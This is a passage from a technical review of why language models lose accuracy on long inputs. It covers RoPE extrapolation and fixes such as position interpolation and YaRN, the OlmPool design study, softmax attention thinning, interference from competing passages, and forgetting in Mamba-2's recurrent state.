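Chen and colleagues showed that this is easy to produce. They fitted sums of RoPE waves to random points between positions 0 and 2,048. The fitted curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it, and nearly every curve they tried had this kind of problem. The exercise shows that the formula permits such values, but not that any particular head in LLaMA produced them, because the curves were not fitted to LLaMA's own scores.

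*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the slow pairs cause the failure. The researchers trained small models, with 345 million weights, on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested them on finding one planted item. With ordinary RoPE, accuracy fell from 100% at 8,000 tokens to 0% at 16,000. In a version whose slow pairs did not turn, accuracy was still 99% at 16,000 and 75% at 32,000.

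### Squeezing the positions

Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, follows from this diagnosis. It replaces every position *m* with m·L/L′, where L is the training length and L′ is the new window. For an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the last token gets position 4,096 and the one before it gets 4,095.875. The slowest pair again rotates by at most 27 degrees, as it did in training. The formula accepts fractions, and because the waves are smooth, they stay well behaved between the positions used in training.

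Compressing the positions makes nearby tokens harder to tell apart. In the fastest-rotating pair, the angle between adjacent tokens shrinks from 57 degrees to 7, so its cosine rises from 0.54 to 0.99, close to the value of 1 for two tokens at the same position.

Without further training, LLaMA with squeezed positions had a perplexity of 16 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, both figures fell to about 7.1, slightly better than the original model at 2,048. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on long texts without squeezing the positions, the distance over which it could retrieve a hidden number grew only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560 after more than 10,000 steps. The main advantage a network has over a brain is that it can be retrained, but here retraining achieved little until the positions were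 squeezed.

Squeezing also changes how the model reads short texts, so it can reduce accuracy even when nobody uses the extra room. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% after extension to 8,192 tokens and to 64.7% after extension to 32,768. On another test of short questions, the larger extension lowered the score by less than two points. Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which would be harder if the model couldn't distinguish neighbouring positions as well.

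Squeezing makes the model treat a text eight times as long as if it were the same text at a smaller scale, so it is a little surprising that it works at all. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) offers the explanation that natural language is approximately self-similar, meaning that dependencies between distant parts of a long text resemble stretched versions of those in a short one. The method can fail for dependencies that don't stretch, such as the one between an adjective and its noun, which stand next to each other however long the text is.

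### Treating fast and slow pairs differently

The blur is unnecessary because the fast pairs needed no correction. An engineer can avoid it by raising the base instead of squeezing positions. For an eightfold extension with *d* = 128, NTK-aware interpolation raises the base from 10,000 to about 82,700. The fastest pair turns exactly as before, the slowest turns eight times as slowly, and the others slow by amounts in between.

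But some of the pairs in between don't slow down enough. A pair with an original period of about 8,400 tokens turned through 176 degrees in training. After the change of base, it reaches 270 degrees at 32,768 tokens, well outside its trained range. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) describes the effect on performance. With a base above 600,000, Llama 2 handled more than 100,000 tokens after fine-tuning on only 4,000, but every base had a clear limit beyond which performance dropped sharply. Engineers can estimate such limits from the periods, though *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) cautions against treating the estimates as strict limits for every model.

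Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, sort the pairs by what training has covered. Let *r* be the number of turns a pair makes within the training length, and *s* the factor by which the window grows. In the settings they recommend for Llama models, a pair with *r* above 32 keeps its speed, a pair with *r* below 1 slows down by the full factor *s*, and a pair in between gets a mixture:

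θ′ = (1 − γ)·θ/s + γ·θ, with γ = (r − 1)/31

For a training length of 4,096 tokens and the original base, 21 pairs keep their speed, 18 slow down fully and 25 get a mixture of the two. YaRN also multiplies all the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is about 1.46 for an eightfold extension (s = 8). This concentrates attention, partly offsetting its tendency to spread more thinly as tokens are added. *Jet-Long* (2026) treats that spreading as a cause of failure separate from unfamiliar angles.

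Peng and colleagues compared the repairs on the smallest LLaMA, extending its context window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. The table gives perplexities on mathematical texts, on which the unmodified model scores 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Repair | At 32,768 tokens, no further training | At 2,048 tokens, after 400 steps | At 32,768 tokens, after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
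| Change of base | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| Pairs treated by speed | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN (the same, with rescaled scores) | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

The middle column shows how much each method harms performance on short texts. Position interpolation does the most harm, as expected from the blur. An engineer can avoid this harm entirely by keeping *s* at 1 until the text exceeds the training length, then raising it as the text grows. Within the training length, the model then computes exactly what it did before.

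Even with these changes, a model's predictions get much worse past the length it was extended to. A version of Llama 2 that Peng and colleagues extended to 64,000 tokens had a perplexity of 2.42 at that length and more than 10 at twice that length. To extend the range further, they had to set a larger *s* and train for another 200 steps.

### Other ways a network fits its training length

Work from 2026 shows that models still perform erratically past their training length, even with these repairs. When Hu and colleagues applied YaRN to their failed model without retraining it, accuracy at finding a single item rose from 0% to 99% at 16,000 tokens, but fell to 74% at 64,000 and 44% at 128,000. Accuracy at following a chain of variable assignments was 42% at the training length and only 21% at 16,000 tokens with YaRN. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026)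 tested a very small model trained at a length of 768 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, YaRN raised its perplexity on a novel from 390 to 421 but cut its perplexity on other text from 63 to 21.

This seems to be partly because the rest of the network also adapts to the training length. In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) found that trained models rely on a particular band of fairly slow pairs for position. In models trained on 2,048 tokens, the band's periods were about 2,650 to 4,100 tokens. Changing the base from 10,000 to a million moved the band to different pairs with similar periods, while doubling the training length raised the period to about 6,300 tokens.

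In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) learned the speeds during training, and a single pair came to dominate, with a period of about 2.2 times the training length. Its wave lowers the scores of distant tokens. If the wave starts at its peak, it reaches its lowest point at about 1.1 times the training length and then rises again, so the penalty on distance would begin to reverse soon after the text exceeded the training length.

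Shi and colleagues then trained a model in which this band and everything slower could not turn. At 4,000 tokens, about twice the training length, it scored 98% on the easiest search task, compared with 0.2% for ordinary RoPE, and its common-sense reasoning on short texts was no worse. But closer testing found failures at 3,000 tokens, which would have been missed by testing only at 2,000 and 4,000, where the model did well.

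A network can become specialised to its training length even without RoPE. Hu and colleagues also trained a model with no position code, which had to work out positions for itself. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training, its average accuracy at 8,000 tokens rose from 82% to 89%, while its accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 42% to 1%. Over the same period, its internal activations came to carry more information about each token's absolute position. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in transformers with another position code. With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero, performance on longer texts peaked early and then fell. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that no part of the network relies too heavily on another, prevented much of the loss.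 After further training with dropout, a modified model of 3 billion weights found every planted item at 64 times its training length.

These results support the premise that parts suit one another only over the range in which they developed. In these models, the fit to the old size also grew tighter as training continued, while accuracy at that size kept improving. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes one such part in a model trained to copy text. The model used a pattern of attention to keep track of its place in the original, and this pattern became patchy and then broke once the copy went beyond the training length. The model had learned a shortcut that worked only for familiar lengths, although it had looked like a general method of copying.

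There may also be a limit that no choice of speeds can avoid. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, consider a head that should prefer one token to another wherever the two appear, but should also detect a shift of one position. Fast pairs provide the sensitivity to position, but their swings can reverse the preference. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison cannot meet both demands beyond some length. The theorem concerns one comparison in one head, and in a model with hundreds of heads, different heads can do the two jobs. In practice, adjusting the fast pairs to suit the task, with no training, raised the accuracy of two 8-billion-weight models by up to 20 and 25 percentage points.

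Oskin avoids unfamiliar positions entirely. His system keeps the latest 8,192 tokens in place, stores everything older outside the window, and brings back passages that share a rare word with the request, placing them at positions within the trained range. With this system, an ordinary model with unchanged weights found planted codes 99 or 100 times out of 100 in texts of up to a million tokens. The system misses passages that the question describes in entirely different words. The full-attention models Oskin tested also had trouble finding such passages at long range.

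### OlmPool: one repair, 26 models

Developers usually extend a window late, after using most of the training budget, so they want to know in advance whether the extension will succeed. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can be predicted. The team used about 170,000 GPU hours to train 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights, called OlmPool, all on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. They then extended each model in the same way, by increasing the RoPE base and training on another 10 billion tokens in texts of 64,000 tokens.

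The models differed mainly in four design choices, all of which appear in well-known open models and have good reasons behind them:

- Normalising queries and keys, which means rescaling them to a standard size before comparing them. This makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Typically 32 heads share 8 sets, which saves memory.
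- Sliding windows, which let three layers out of every four attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. This also saves memory.
- A training length of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 before the extension, which makes training faster.

The researchers tested the 26 extended models on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks that includes retrieval, answering questions about documents and learning from examples in the text. At 32,000 tokens, the scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst model scored little more than half as high as the best. Scores on RULER ranged from about 45 to 68. The models differed this much in accuracy even though all of them had received a working repair for their positions and none broke down.

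Almost nothing developers normally measure before extension would have predicted this. The researchers computed R², the share of the variation in final scores that a measure accounts for. It was 0.29 for the prediction error at the end of the main training and 0.17 for the average of 16 ordinary benchmarks. Among samples of unseen text, the best predictor was perplexity on Wikipedia articles, at 0.39, while academic papers and code, where one might expect distant passages to matter more, gave 0.20 or less. HELMET itself, at 8,000 tokens before the extension, reached only 0.32. The prediction error at the end of the extension gave only 0.06.

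Counting how many of the four choices a model contained gave 0.67. When the researchers predicted each model from the other 25, the figure was 0.61, so the result does not depend on testing the rule on the same models used to fit it. The count also did better than a formula that weighted each choice separately. But the rule comes from 26 related models, so the figure can't be expected to carry over to a very different design.

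### Why minor choices do damage together

Most of the choices had little effect on their own. A shorter training length or sliding windows lowered scores by one or two points on average, and changing only the random starting weights moved the long-text scores by about 8% of their range, or about two points on HELMET. Normalisation had a larger effect. Adding it to the design of Llama 3, together with a change in where each layer normalises its output, lowered the score by 3.8 points, and the opposite change in the design of Olmo 3 raised it by 6.

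Together, the design choices reduced performance by more than the sum of their separate losses. Sliding windows reduced it by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. The worst model used both, along with normalisation applied to each attention head separately.

Bertsch and colleagues argue that each choice restricts what attention can express, and that a network can work around one restriction more easily than several. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each has 1,024 separate sets of keys it can use to find something far back in a text. Sliding windows leave only 8 layers with access to the whole text, which reduces the number of sets to 256. Grouped-query attention alone also leaves 256, and the two together leave 64. If a model needs, say, 100 such sets to handle long texts well, either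 choice alone is harmless, but combining them is not. On short texts the layers with sliding windows can still reach everything, which may be why the problem didn't show up on ordinary benchmarks.

The restrictions can also overlap. Models with all four choices were not consistently worse than models with three, perhaps because a 4,096-token training length and a 4,096-token sliding window limit the network's training in much the same way.

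More training on long texts did not close the gap. The researchers extended the context windows of three of the designs using 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens, and all three improved. But even after 50 billion tokens, which made up more than a quarter of all the text it had read, the worst design scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion. A different recipe based on YaRN gave lower scores but the same ranking. In a separate pair of designs, the difference persisted when the main training ran to 2 trillion tokens. Retraining can adjust weights but can't add sets of keys that the design leaves out, so a network's parts can readjust after each enlargement only as far as the design allows.

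To compare the models internally, the researchers recorded attention on 100 long documents. The models differed most clearly by whether their queries and keys were normalised. Models without this normalisation put a large share of their attention on the first tokens of the text, whatever those tokens were. These tokens are called attention sinks, and one theory is that they absorb attention a head doesn't need. In OlmPool, stronger sinks correlated with better scores on long texts (R² = 0.38), although many engineers regard sinks as a defect.

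The rest of the analysis was less conclusive. Models without normalisation also spread their attention more widely. The researchers count this as a good sign, but earlier work had found the wider spread in models *with* normalisation and blamed it for their trouble with long texts. The researchers also looked for heads that specialise in retrieving information from far back, but found very low retrieval scores in every model and little difference between good models and bad ones. The models may have been too weak for such heads to show. So far, the researchers have identified signs that accompany success but have not explained it.

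Because researchers knew how RoPE works, they could work out which pairs would leave their range, at what length, and what to do about it. That knowledge did not help them predict which of the 26 models would extend well, because all of them had the same repair. The models' ordinary test results did not help either. But when Bertsch and colleagues extended early copies of two designs after only 70 billion tokens of training, the better design was already ahead. A developer can therefore discover a poor design while it is still easy to change, but only by extending the model and testing it on long texts.

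## Competition for attention as the window fills

A model can do worse on a long text even when every position in it is familiar, because each added token takes attention from the others. The amount it takes depends on its attention score. This competition affects even models trained on long texts from the start.

### How attention thins out

Suppose the answer to a question depends on one token in the text, and this token scores 8 points higher than every other. With *n* tokens in the window, its share of the attention is

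a = e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, a token with an 8-point lead gets 2,981/3,980, or 0.75, of the attention among 1,000 tokens. Among 32,000 tokens, the same token gets 2,981/34,980, or about 0.09, for the same question. To get back to 0.75, it needs a lead of about 11.5 points. The extra 3.5 is ln 32, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the text has grown.

A rival does far more damage than an ordinary token. If one of the other 999 tokens also scores 8 points above the rest, the relevant token's share falls from 0.75 to 0.43. Lowering it that far with ordinary tokens would take about 3,000 more of them. Ordinary tokens also get a tiny share each, and their values may largely cancel out in the sum, but the rival gets a share of 0.43, so the output is mostly an even blend of the right value and a wrong one.

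If the relevant token's score led by 12 points instead of 8, it would keep 0.84 of the attention among 32,000 tokens, but another token with an equal score would still cut that to 0.46. A model with sharp enough attention can therefore be nearly unaffected by length and still be distracted by tokens that score as high as the relevant one.

### Proofs that thinning is inevitable

Softmax converts each token's score into a share of attention by dividing the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials of all *n* tokens' scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that softmax must spread attention out as a text grows. Let δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores a head can produce. The highest exponential is e^δ times the lowest, and the sum is at least *n* times the lowest, so no token's share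 can exceed e^δ/n. If δ stays bounded as *n* grows, every share shrinks towards zero.

The rest of the proof shows that δ has an upper limit. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the numbers that enter its first layer lie within fixed limits. Attention outputs an average, which cannot fall outside the range of the values it averages. The other layers are continuous functions, which turn one limited range into another. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits in every layer, however long the text is.

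The theorem does not establish how long a text has to be before this matters. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's open Gemma models on a file of about 4,000 tokens and measured δ in every head. In the smaller model, it averaged 5.7. With 32,000 tokens, a head whose scores never spread further than that could give no single token more than 1% of its attention. But the widest spread in the same model was 14.8, which would allow one token among a million to receive up to 72%. If retrieval depends on a few very sharp heads, the inevitable thinning may not matter at the window lengths now available.

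*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) shows how training can fit a network to a particular input length. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. In a simple network for this task, the first symbol counts e^c times as much as any other, where *c* depends on the weights. If *c* is 3, the first symbol counts about 20 times as much, which is enough to determine the answer for any string of 10 symbols. But if a string of 1,000 symbols begins with a 1, followed by 480 more 1s and 519 0s, the 1s count for about 500 and the 0s for 519, so the network gives the wrong answer.

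Training on strings of up to *N* symbols only has to raise e^c above *N*, so a network that works at those lengths may fail on longer strings. When Chiang and Cholak trained networks on strings of 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than chance.

Veličković and colleagues found a more gradual decline in a single-head attention network they trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Some of the decline is probably because the largest of 16,384 random numbers is usually only slightly larger than the second largest.

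### Corrections that grow with the text

Because the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the length, Chiang and Cholak multiply every score by ln n. The first symbol in their example then has n^c votes, which is enough at any length once c reaches 1. Networks trained with this change classified strings of 1,000 symbols perfectly, whatever length they had trained on. In a translation system trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens, the change raised the score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations.

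Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, tested whether attention scores should grow with the logarithm of the context length by letting a small model learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. His method multiplies the scores by s·ln n, where *n* is the number of tokens and each head learns its own *s*. If *s* makes the multiplier 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 1.5 at 32,000, so the relevant token's lead of 8 points becomes 12 and it receives 0.84 of the attention.

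Models trained this way still predicted text well at about ten times their training length. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) tested the method with several position codes and found that it improved retrieval beyond the training length for nearly all of them. But when Nakanishi made the switch after training, the model had trouble with short texts. Switching for the last eighth of training recovered much of the benefit, presumably because the other weights had time to readjust.

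Too strong a correction also does harm. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified transformer in which too small a multiplier makes all the tokens' representations collapse together, while too large a multiplier stops the tokens from exchanging information. In their model, the boundary between these two failures lies at a multiplier that grows like ln n, which supports the rescaling in YaRN.

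Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, find that the right growth rate for the multiplier depends on how many close competitors a longer text brings. If keys are lists of *d* numbers that point in random directions, the multiplier must grow like n^(2/(d−1)), where *n* is the length of the text. For a text 32 times as long, the multiplier must be 32 times as large when *d* is 3, but only 1.06 times as large when *d* is 128. The keys in a real model lie between these extremes, so no single formula is likely to suit every head and every text.

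None of these corrections helps against an exact rival. Multiplying two equal scores by the same number leaves them equal.

### Losses with the added text hidden

*Context Rot*, a report by the database company Chroma, found that 18 language models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. But longer inputs usually contain more distracting material, so such results do not show whether length or content causes the decline.

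Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argued that a longer input is enough by itself to lower a model's performance. They split short problems into the evidence and the question and put filler between them. When the input was 30,000 tokens long, with most of the tokens from essays, the open model Llama 3.1 could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

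They then hid the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The hidden tokens still counted, but only towards the position numbers. They received no share of attention, so thinning could not occur. Yet with 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, from 86% to 67% on school mathematics, from 63% to 42% on the multiple-choice questions and from 57% to 7% at programming. The accuracy of Mistral, another open model, fell by between 8 and 34 points.

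In a further test, Du and colleagues put filler made of blank spaces, visible to the model, before the evidence, so that the evidence was now directly next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The commercial models tested with blank spaces mostly lost much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors in adding three numbers at any length, and Gemini improved at school mathematics as the filler grew. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the published table gives identical numbers for two tasks.

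### Losses that depend on the content

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November 2026. He placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random point in a text and asked for the river's code at the end. Each trial compared four versions with the same statement and question:

- a short version with nothing else in it
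- one with neutral filler, consisting of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence
- one with competing statements in the same form, each about one of 51 nouns chosen at random
- one with the filler hidden, as in Du and colleagues' experiment

The last three were the same length. Liu ran five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on texts of 512 to 32,000 tokens, or up to the model's limit if that was lower.

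Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Liu tested with the longest inputs, answered correctly in 96% to 100% of trials with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but in only 11% to 21% when competing statements took its place. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was also 46 points lower when the filler numbers were hidden from attention than when the same numbers were visible.

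This undermines the hidden-filler experiment as a measure of the effect of length. Models never encounter a stretch of positions with nothing to attend to in training, so hiding tokens removes one problem but creates another. But this does not refute everything Du and colleagues found. Liu reproduced their losses on multiple-choice questions in two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. Visible blank spaces also cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on such questions from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, whereas other neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Length may matter more for reasoning than for looking things up, or thousands of consecutive spaces may be unusual enough to disrupt a small model.

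Nearly all the decline in performance on the retrieval task came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was at least 97%, even with many statements about other nouns. With one or more contradictions, accuracy was between 25% and 52%. The number of statements that shared only the form explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the models' losses.

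Much of what Liu calls competition is contradiction. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, and nothing marks either as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Guessing among the stated codes would be right roughly a third of the time in texts of this length, which is within the range Liu measured. The longer texts contained more contradictions, about 50 on average at 32,000 tokens, so the accuracy of 11% to 21% is weak evidence of how well the model reads. The result for neutral filler does not have this problem and is more informative.

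### Attention as a predictor of failure

Liu also measured attention mass, the share of attention that falls on a given piece of the text. For each model, he picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short version, then recorded how much attention they gave it in the other versions. Over 126,473 trials with texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about 32% and length 2% to 3%.

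The comparison somewhat favours attention, because length varied only fourfold within each of these ranges. Attention also explained only 2% to 10% of the variation when no statement contradicted the evidence. There was less to predict in these texts because the losses were small, but attention mass may have predicted well overall mainly because it reflects whether a contradicting statement is present.

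In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention mass on the evidence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short text. Below that threshold, the loss rose steeply. A user who adds material gradually might see no effect for a long time and then a sudden run of wrong answers. The threshold differed between models, so an engineer would have to measure it for each one.

Liu never altered the attention itself, so the trials show only that lost attention and errors occur together. If raising the attention on the evidence by hand restored the right answers, that would show that lost attention causes the errors. All the trials also used a single artificial task and models of at most 3 billion weights.

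### Distractors that do not contradict the answer

Other experiments test competition more fairly by using distractors that leave the question with one right answer. *MUDDLE* (2026) added documents that were on the same topic as the source but did not contain the answer. For GPT-5-mini, these lowered accuracy more than random documents of the same length, which had almost no effect. The difference was small, however, and varied between models.

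*Back to the Question* (2026) tested models that read both images and text by giving them up to five irrelevant pictures. Five real pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, while five black rectangles of the same size lowered it by 3.2. Averaged over the benchmarks, the pictures' content accounted for 69% to 81% of the loss, depending on the model. But on one benchmark, one model lost about three-quarters as much accuracy with black rectangles as with real pictures, so the length of the input or the number of images is sometimes the main problem.

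*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that, in questions about collections of documents, a small share of hard distractors causes most of the loss in accuracy. Removing 90% of them may restore only a fraction of that loss. The attention formula gives reason to expect this. A relevant token competing with ten distractor tokens with equal scores keeps at most 1/11 of the attention. Removing nine of them raises its share only to 1/2, which restores less than half of what it had lost.

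Shortening a text is an unreliable way to test whether its length was the problem, because the result depends on which parts are cut. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared indiscriminate cutting with removing only irrelevant material, using four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On every benchmark, the two methods led to different conclusions about whether shortening the text helps, and sometimes to opposite ones.

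### How far this holds for large models

The best evidence on large models comes from a control experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about models that keep rewriting their own notes, and the experiment was meant to rule out input length alone as the cause of the decline the researchers saw. They gave the models puzzles that require working out a rule from examples, and padded the input with other puzzles, with or without solutions. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

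| Model | Padding | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Without solutions | 44.2% at 98,844 tokens | 42.0% at 790,535 tokens |
| GPT-5.4 | Without solutions | 28.2% at 98,844 tokens | 24.6% at 790,535 tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | With solutions | 61.0% at 250,625 tokens | 59.2% at 733,137 tokens |
| GPT-5.4 | With solutions | 43.4% at 250,625 tokens | 41.2% at 733,137 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | With solutions | 87.6% at 250,625 tokens | 86.0% at 733,137 tokens |

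None of the differences was statistically significant, but all were declines, and with ten runs per condition the test is not very sensitive. For GPT-5.5 without solutions, the spread between runs is compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of about 5 points. Even so, 690,000 extra tokens of similar-looking puzzles did little harm, which agrees with Liu's result for statements that share the form of the evidence without contradicting it.

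Even the shorter inputs were long, so the table doesn't measure losses in the first 100,000 tokens, which could be larger. Elsewhere in the same work, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% on such puzzles with no stored memory, ten points more than with 98,844 tokens of padding, although the two experiments may have used different settings.

*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google Research, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could accurately answer simple factual questions about a document that nearly filled its context window, wherever in the document the fact appeared.

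Large models have much more trouble finding a passage when the text contains others very similar to it. In the eight-needle version of a test called MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must give the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a personal blog, reports scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. CodingFleet, a software vendor, lists 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in that range.

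These figures are second-hand, and without scores on short conversations they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length. Still, GPT-5.4 lost under 4 points when hundreds of thousands of tokens of padding were added, though it failed most of the time when it had to tell eight similar items apart. Opus 4.7 also did far worse than its predecessor, which had a window of the same size, so the ability to tell similar items apart doesn't automatically improve with each new model. By December 2026 the leading companies had replaced all these models, and their successors may do better.

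### Interference or destabilisation

Most context rot looks like ordinary interference between similar items. People also confuse a new telephone number with an old one more easily than with a shopping list. A model that gives the wrong code for the river still answers clearly and to the point. This error can occur without anything inside the model leaving its trained range, since one contradictory sentence can cause it in a text of 512 tokens. Enlarging the window therefore creates no new fault of this kind, but it makes room for more competing passages. A lawyer who could once load only the final contract might now add twelve drafts, and the model may quote a clause from the wrong one.

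The loss is also largely reversible. Du and colleagues asked Mistral to recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could still solve many of the problems it had been missing, but only from a text without the filler. The method works only if the model can first find the right passage.

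Two findings fit the description less well. The networks that failed on strings longer than those in training had parts tuned to the old size, and the models that failed when hidden tokens left a gap in their positions probably did too. But in both cases the result was again lost accuracy.

The other exception is the behavior of models during long searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four open models, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, as they looked for answers over many steps. Long before the window was full, the models often gave up or gave a wrong answer while saying they were unsure. They did this more as records of failed attempts accumulated, and prompting them to keep searching hardly helped. Giving up is a change in behavior as well as a loss of accuracy, so it is closer to the changes of character that can occur in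 long sessions. It may also be a sensible response to repeated failure, and a person reading the same record might also give up.

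## Fixed-size memories that do not learn to forget

A recurrent network adds everything it reads into its fixed-size state and cannot separate the items exactly afterwards. To stay usable on a long text, it has to learn during training how to forget.

### How a recurrent state is updated

Mamba-2, which Tri Dao and Albert Gu published in 2024, is a family of open recurrent language models with a simple update rule. Each layer has many heads, and each head keeps a state *h*, a table with 128 rows and 64 columns. At token *t* the head computes

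hₜ = αₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

Here *xₜ* is a list of 64 numbers that holds the token's content, and *bₜ* is a list of 128 numbers that is its key. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a table of the same shape as the state, so the head can add it to the state. To read from the state, the head multiplies it by a query of 128 numbers. If the query matches the key of an earlier token, the result is roughly that token's content.

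The retention factor, αₜ, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the head erases its state before writing, and at 1 it keeps everything. A constant factor of 0.99 would reduce an item to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and to almost nothing after 1,000. The head computes a new factor from each token, so it can keep its contents through one passage and clear them at the next. In Mamba-2 a single number sets both how much the head forgets and how strongly it writes, so writing an item more strongly also erases more of the old content.

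### Why stored items interfere

If a state has only two rows and one column, keys are pairs of numbers and each content is a single number. Suppose the head stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). The state is then (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. But a third key cannot be at right angles to both. If the head stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), it adds (6, 8) and the state becomes (11, 11). The query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5, and even the newest item comes back as 15.4 instead of 10. If the head had halved the old state before writing, the newest item would have come back as 12.7.

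With 128 rows, up to 128 keys could be at right angles to one another, but keys that depend on the words of a text won't line up so neatly. If they point in random directions, two keys typically overlap by about 1/√128, or 0.09. Each stored item then adds a small error of random sign to every reading. The squares of such errors add up, so with *n* other items of equal strength

noise / signal = √(n/128)

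The noise is half as large as the signal with 32 other items and equal to it with 128.

Forgetting limits the noise. If the retention factor is always 0.99, the squared strengths of the stored items add up to 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, which approaches 50 however long the text is. The interference is therefore never more than about 50 full-strength items would produce. Relative to the newest item's signal, the noise power stays near 50/128, or 0.39, and the noise amplitude, its square root, stays near 0.63. But an item from 50 tokens ago has faded to 0.61 of its original strength, so it is already about as weak as the noise.

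### Why a larger state can remove the pressure to forget

Suppose each training text contains 128 items, and the rest of the network still works with noise of up to three-quarters of the signal. The table gives the noise when the head reads its newest item.

| State | Retention factor | Noise after 128 items | Noise after 1,024 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 rows | 1 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| 128 rows | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
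| 256 rows | 1 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| 256 rows | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

With 128 rows, a head that keeps everything makes too many errors on the training texts, so training lowers its retention factor. With 256 rows, a head can keep everything and stay within the error tolerance. Training favours this because the first item is still at full strength at the end of the text, whereas a retention factor of 0.99 would reduce it to 0.28. On a text with 1,024 items, however, the 256-row head's noise is twice its signal and it can't recall even what it has just read, while the 128-row head, which had to learn to forget, still works.

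The last row shows that the larger state would work better than the smaller one at either length if its head forgot. The problem is how the head learned to use that capacity during training. Real heads learn their keys and vary their retention factors, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict where any actual model fails.

### The evidence from *Stuffed Mamba*

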